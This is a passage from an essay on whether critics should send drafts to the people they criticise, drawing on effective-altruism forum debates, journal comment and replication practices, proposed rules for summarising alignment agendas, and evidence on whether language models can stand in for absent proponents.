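In the same week as the Redwood critique, Kaufman (2023) made a milder proposal in *Run Posts By Orgs*, asking critics to send organisations a draft about a week before publication unless the matter was urgent. An organisation taken by surprise must either drop its other work to respond or reply late, when most readers have moved on. With a week's notice, it can publish its reply alongside the criticism. He gave the example of a critic of the Happier Lives Institute, a charity evaluator, who shared a draft and got a much more detailed reply as a result.

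Kaufman did not give organisations a veto. He thought critics could ignore requests for changes and, after waiting a reasonable time, requests for more time. He admitted that the practice would keep a few good posts from being published, because some people lose the will to publish if they can't do it straight away, and he had written his own post in a single sitting.

Sarah Levin replied that sharing a draft works well with cooperative organisations and badly with defensive ones, and that organisations have to show which kind they are. She would contact GiveWell, another charity evaluator, because it had thanked and even paid its critics, but not the Centre for Effective Altruism, which she said had once broken a request for confidentiality so that it could prepare its answer to a critic. Another reader thought advance notice mattered less when an organisation had just made a controversial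 statement, because it should expect criticism and a response to the statement gets less attention if it comes eight days later. Kaufman added an exception for critics who fear retaliation or have had a bad experience with the organisation.

Opinion also differed between sites. When one reader compared the post's net scores, it had 171 on the Effective Altruism Forum and 19 on LessWrong. Some LessWrong readers feared that people would use the practice to dismiss any critic who skipped it. This is a serious risk with a soft norm, because readers may treat a critic's failure to email first as evidence that the criticism is wrong. The Forum's staff recommended sharing drafts but said they would not ban anyone for publishing without doing so.

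There is a little evidence on how long people take to reply. The blogger Elizabeth, who had been wary of asking for comment before publishing, tried it with a post that mentioned many people and organisations. She sent 14 requests, and ten people had answered by the start of the next day, more than half of them within a few hours. She noted that nobody had more than a few paragraphs to check. Checking a summary of a whole research agenda would take longer, but her experience suggests that a week is often enough.

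Vague arrangements for sharing a draft can still cause trouble. In April 2025 Vetted Causes, a small charity evaluator, sent a draft to the animal charity Sinergia one day before it planned to publish, with most of the citations missing. Sinergia had asked to see the draft before saying how much time it needed, but Vetted Causes had overlooked the request. Vetted Causes postponed publication. A critic can avoid this by stating the deadline at the start, saying whether the text can still change, and sending the sources with the draft.

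In return, critics have asked organisations to answer questions early. A reply is much more useful before someone has spent 30 hours on a polished draft. The same applies to research agendas, where the answer to one question about an assumption might show the critic that the whole objection is mistaken.

### What journals and replicators do

Scientific journals have long had rules for this. *Nature* asks critics of a paper to contact its authors before submitting a comment, and to include the correspondence. If the editors pursue the comment, they normally invite a reply and publish the two together. The authors can't suppress the criticism. The process can still be exhausting for the critic. *How to Publish a Scientific Comment in 1 2 3 Easy Steps* (2009), by the physicist Rick Trebino, uses 123 numbered steps to describe his attempt to publish one comment.

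Kahneman proposed something similar for psychologists who repeat other people's experiments. In *A New Etiquette for Replication* (2014), he argued that they should send the original authors a detailed plan and ask for comments, because published descriptions often omit details that affect the result. Replicators could reject suggestions but would have to explain why, and they would submit the correspondence with their paper.

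Other researchers objected that a published method should be complete enough for a stranger to follow. If an effect appears only when its discoverer gives private advice, the original paper claimed too much. They also worried that authors could blame any failure on advice the replicators had rejected.

Latham and Erez's dispute about goals supports Kahneman, since it resulted largely from instructions that neither had fully published. A larger test, *Many Labs 5* (Ebersole, Mathur and colleagues, 2020), gives him less support. It repeated ten replications whose designs had worried the original researchers, using both the old design and one revised after expert review. The median effect, measured as a correlation, was 0.04 with the old designs and 0.05 with the revised ones, compared with 0.37 in the original studies. Those concerns about design therefore did not explain most of the failures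 to replicate.

Consulting the proponents of an alignment agenda is worth a week of a critic's time because it sometimes turns up a detail the critic missed. But a proponent's objection to a summary is not in itself evidence that the criticism fails, so the critic still has to check whether the correction affects the argument.

### Four possible rules

| Rule | Accuracy | Delay | Risk of a veto |
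|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory approval | High on what proponents believe, but the wording may become vague | Unlimited | High |
| Compulsory request with a deadline | Nearly as high if they answer, no better than before if they don't | One or two weeks | Low, if silence counts as permission |
| Right of reply printed beside the criticism | Mistakes stay in the text, but readers see the correction | None, if the reply can follow later | Very low |
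| Independent judge | High if the judge knows the subject; can also check confidential evidence | Probably weeks | Passes to the judge |

Asking proponents to check a summary by a deadline works best when the critic also prints their reply. The check catches simple mistakes, and the reply covers alleged mistakes that the critic won't concede. Suppose a critic of debate sends Buhl and colleagues a one-page summary with a deadline and a list of sources. A week later, the critic publishes the summary and marks each sentence as accepted, disputed or unanswered. If two of them disagree with each other, the critic prints both objections. The critic may call the summary approved only if Buhl and colleagues accepted all of it.

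The reply has to be easy to find. One writer on alignment has twice put the other side's replies in boxes inside the post, next to the claims they answer, and let that side have the last word there.

A judge is worth the extra time when readers can't check the evidence, as with the confidential complaints about Conjecture. The judge could talk to the sources and report whether they supported the accusation. But AI safety is a small field, and anyone who knows enough to judge a dispute may have worked with one side or received money from its funder. Readers can judge an ordinary argument about published research themselves.

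Even the request should have exceptions. Someone who finds a fault in a safety method that a company is about to use should report it at once, and someone who fears retaliation should be free to publish without warning the proponents.

### Can a language model answer for an absent proponent?

A critic who hears nothing by the deadline could give a language model everything the proponents have written and ask it to object on their behalf. Models are well suited to part of this job, such as comparing each sentence of a summary with its source, finding missing conditions, and checking whether a later paper has replaced the protocol being criticized. Mellers and colleagues used models in 2026 to extract the claims of rival camps from their writings, though researchers took part throughout.

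Judging the proposals themselves is much harder. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose the better AI safety proposal in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. Random guessing would match the best model's score about one time in 25, and a top score that high is more likely to occur by chance when several models are tested.

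*TASTE* measures whether a model can tell which proposal is better, whereas a stand-in has to predict what a particular person would say about a summary. A model could therefore do badly on *TASTE* and still be a good stand-in. However, research on imitating individuals is not encouraging either. In *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave models extensive information about members of an American survey panel and had the models answer new questions as those people. Across 19 studies, the models' answers correlated with the people's own at only about 0.2 on average. The models' answers also varied less than the people's. A stand-in with the same fault would tend to give the typical view of debate researchers and miss what is unusual about Irving's.

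A model's answers also can't reflect a change of mind that nobody has written down. In early 2026, for example, a model could have defended the hope about obfuscated arguments that Irving had put his name to in 2025, although he would soon qualify it in an interview.

Researchers could test how well a model stands in for proponents by having both mark the same new summaries separately. Old examples such as Shah's draft would be a poor test, because the corrections have been public for years and the model may have seen them. Suppose proponents object to five sentences out of 40, and the model flags eight, including four of those five. The critic would have to recheck eight sentences to fix four mistakes, which is worth an hour. But the mistake the model missed might be the most important, so the critic should still describe the summary as unanswered.
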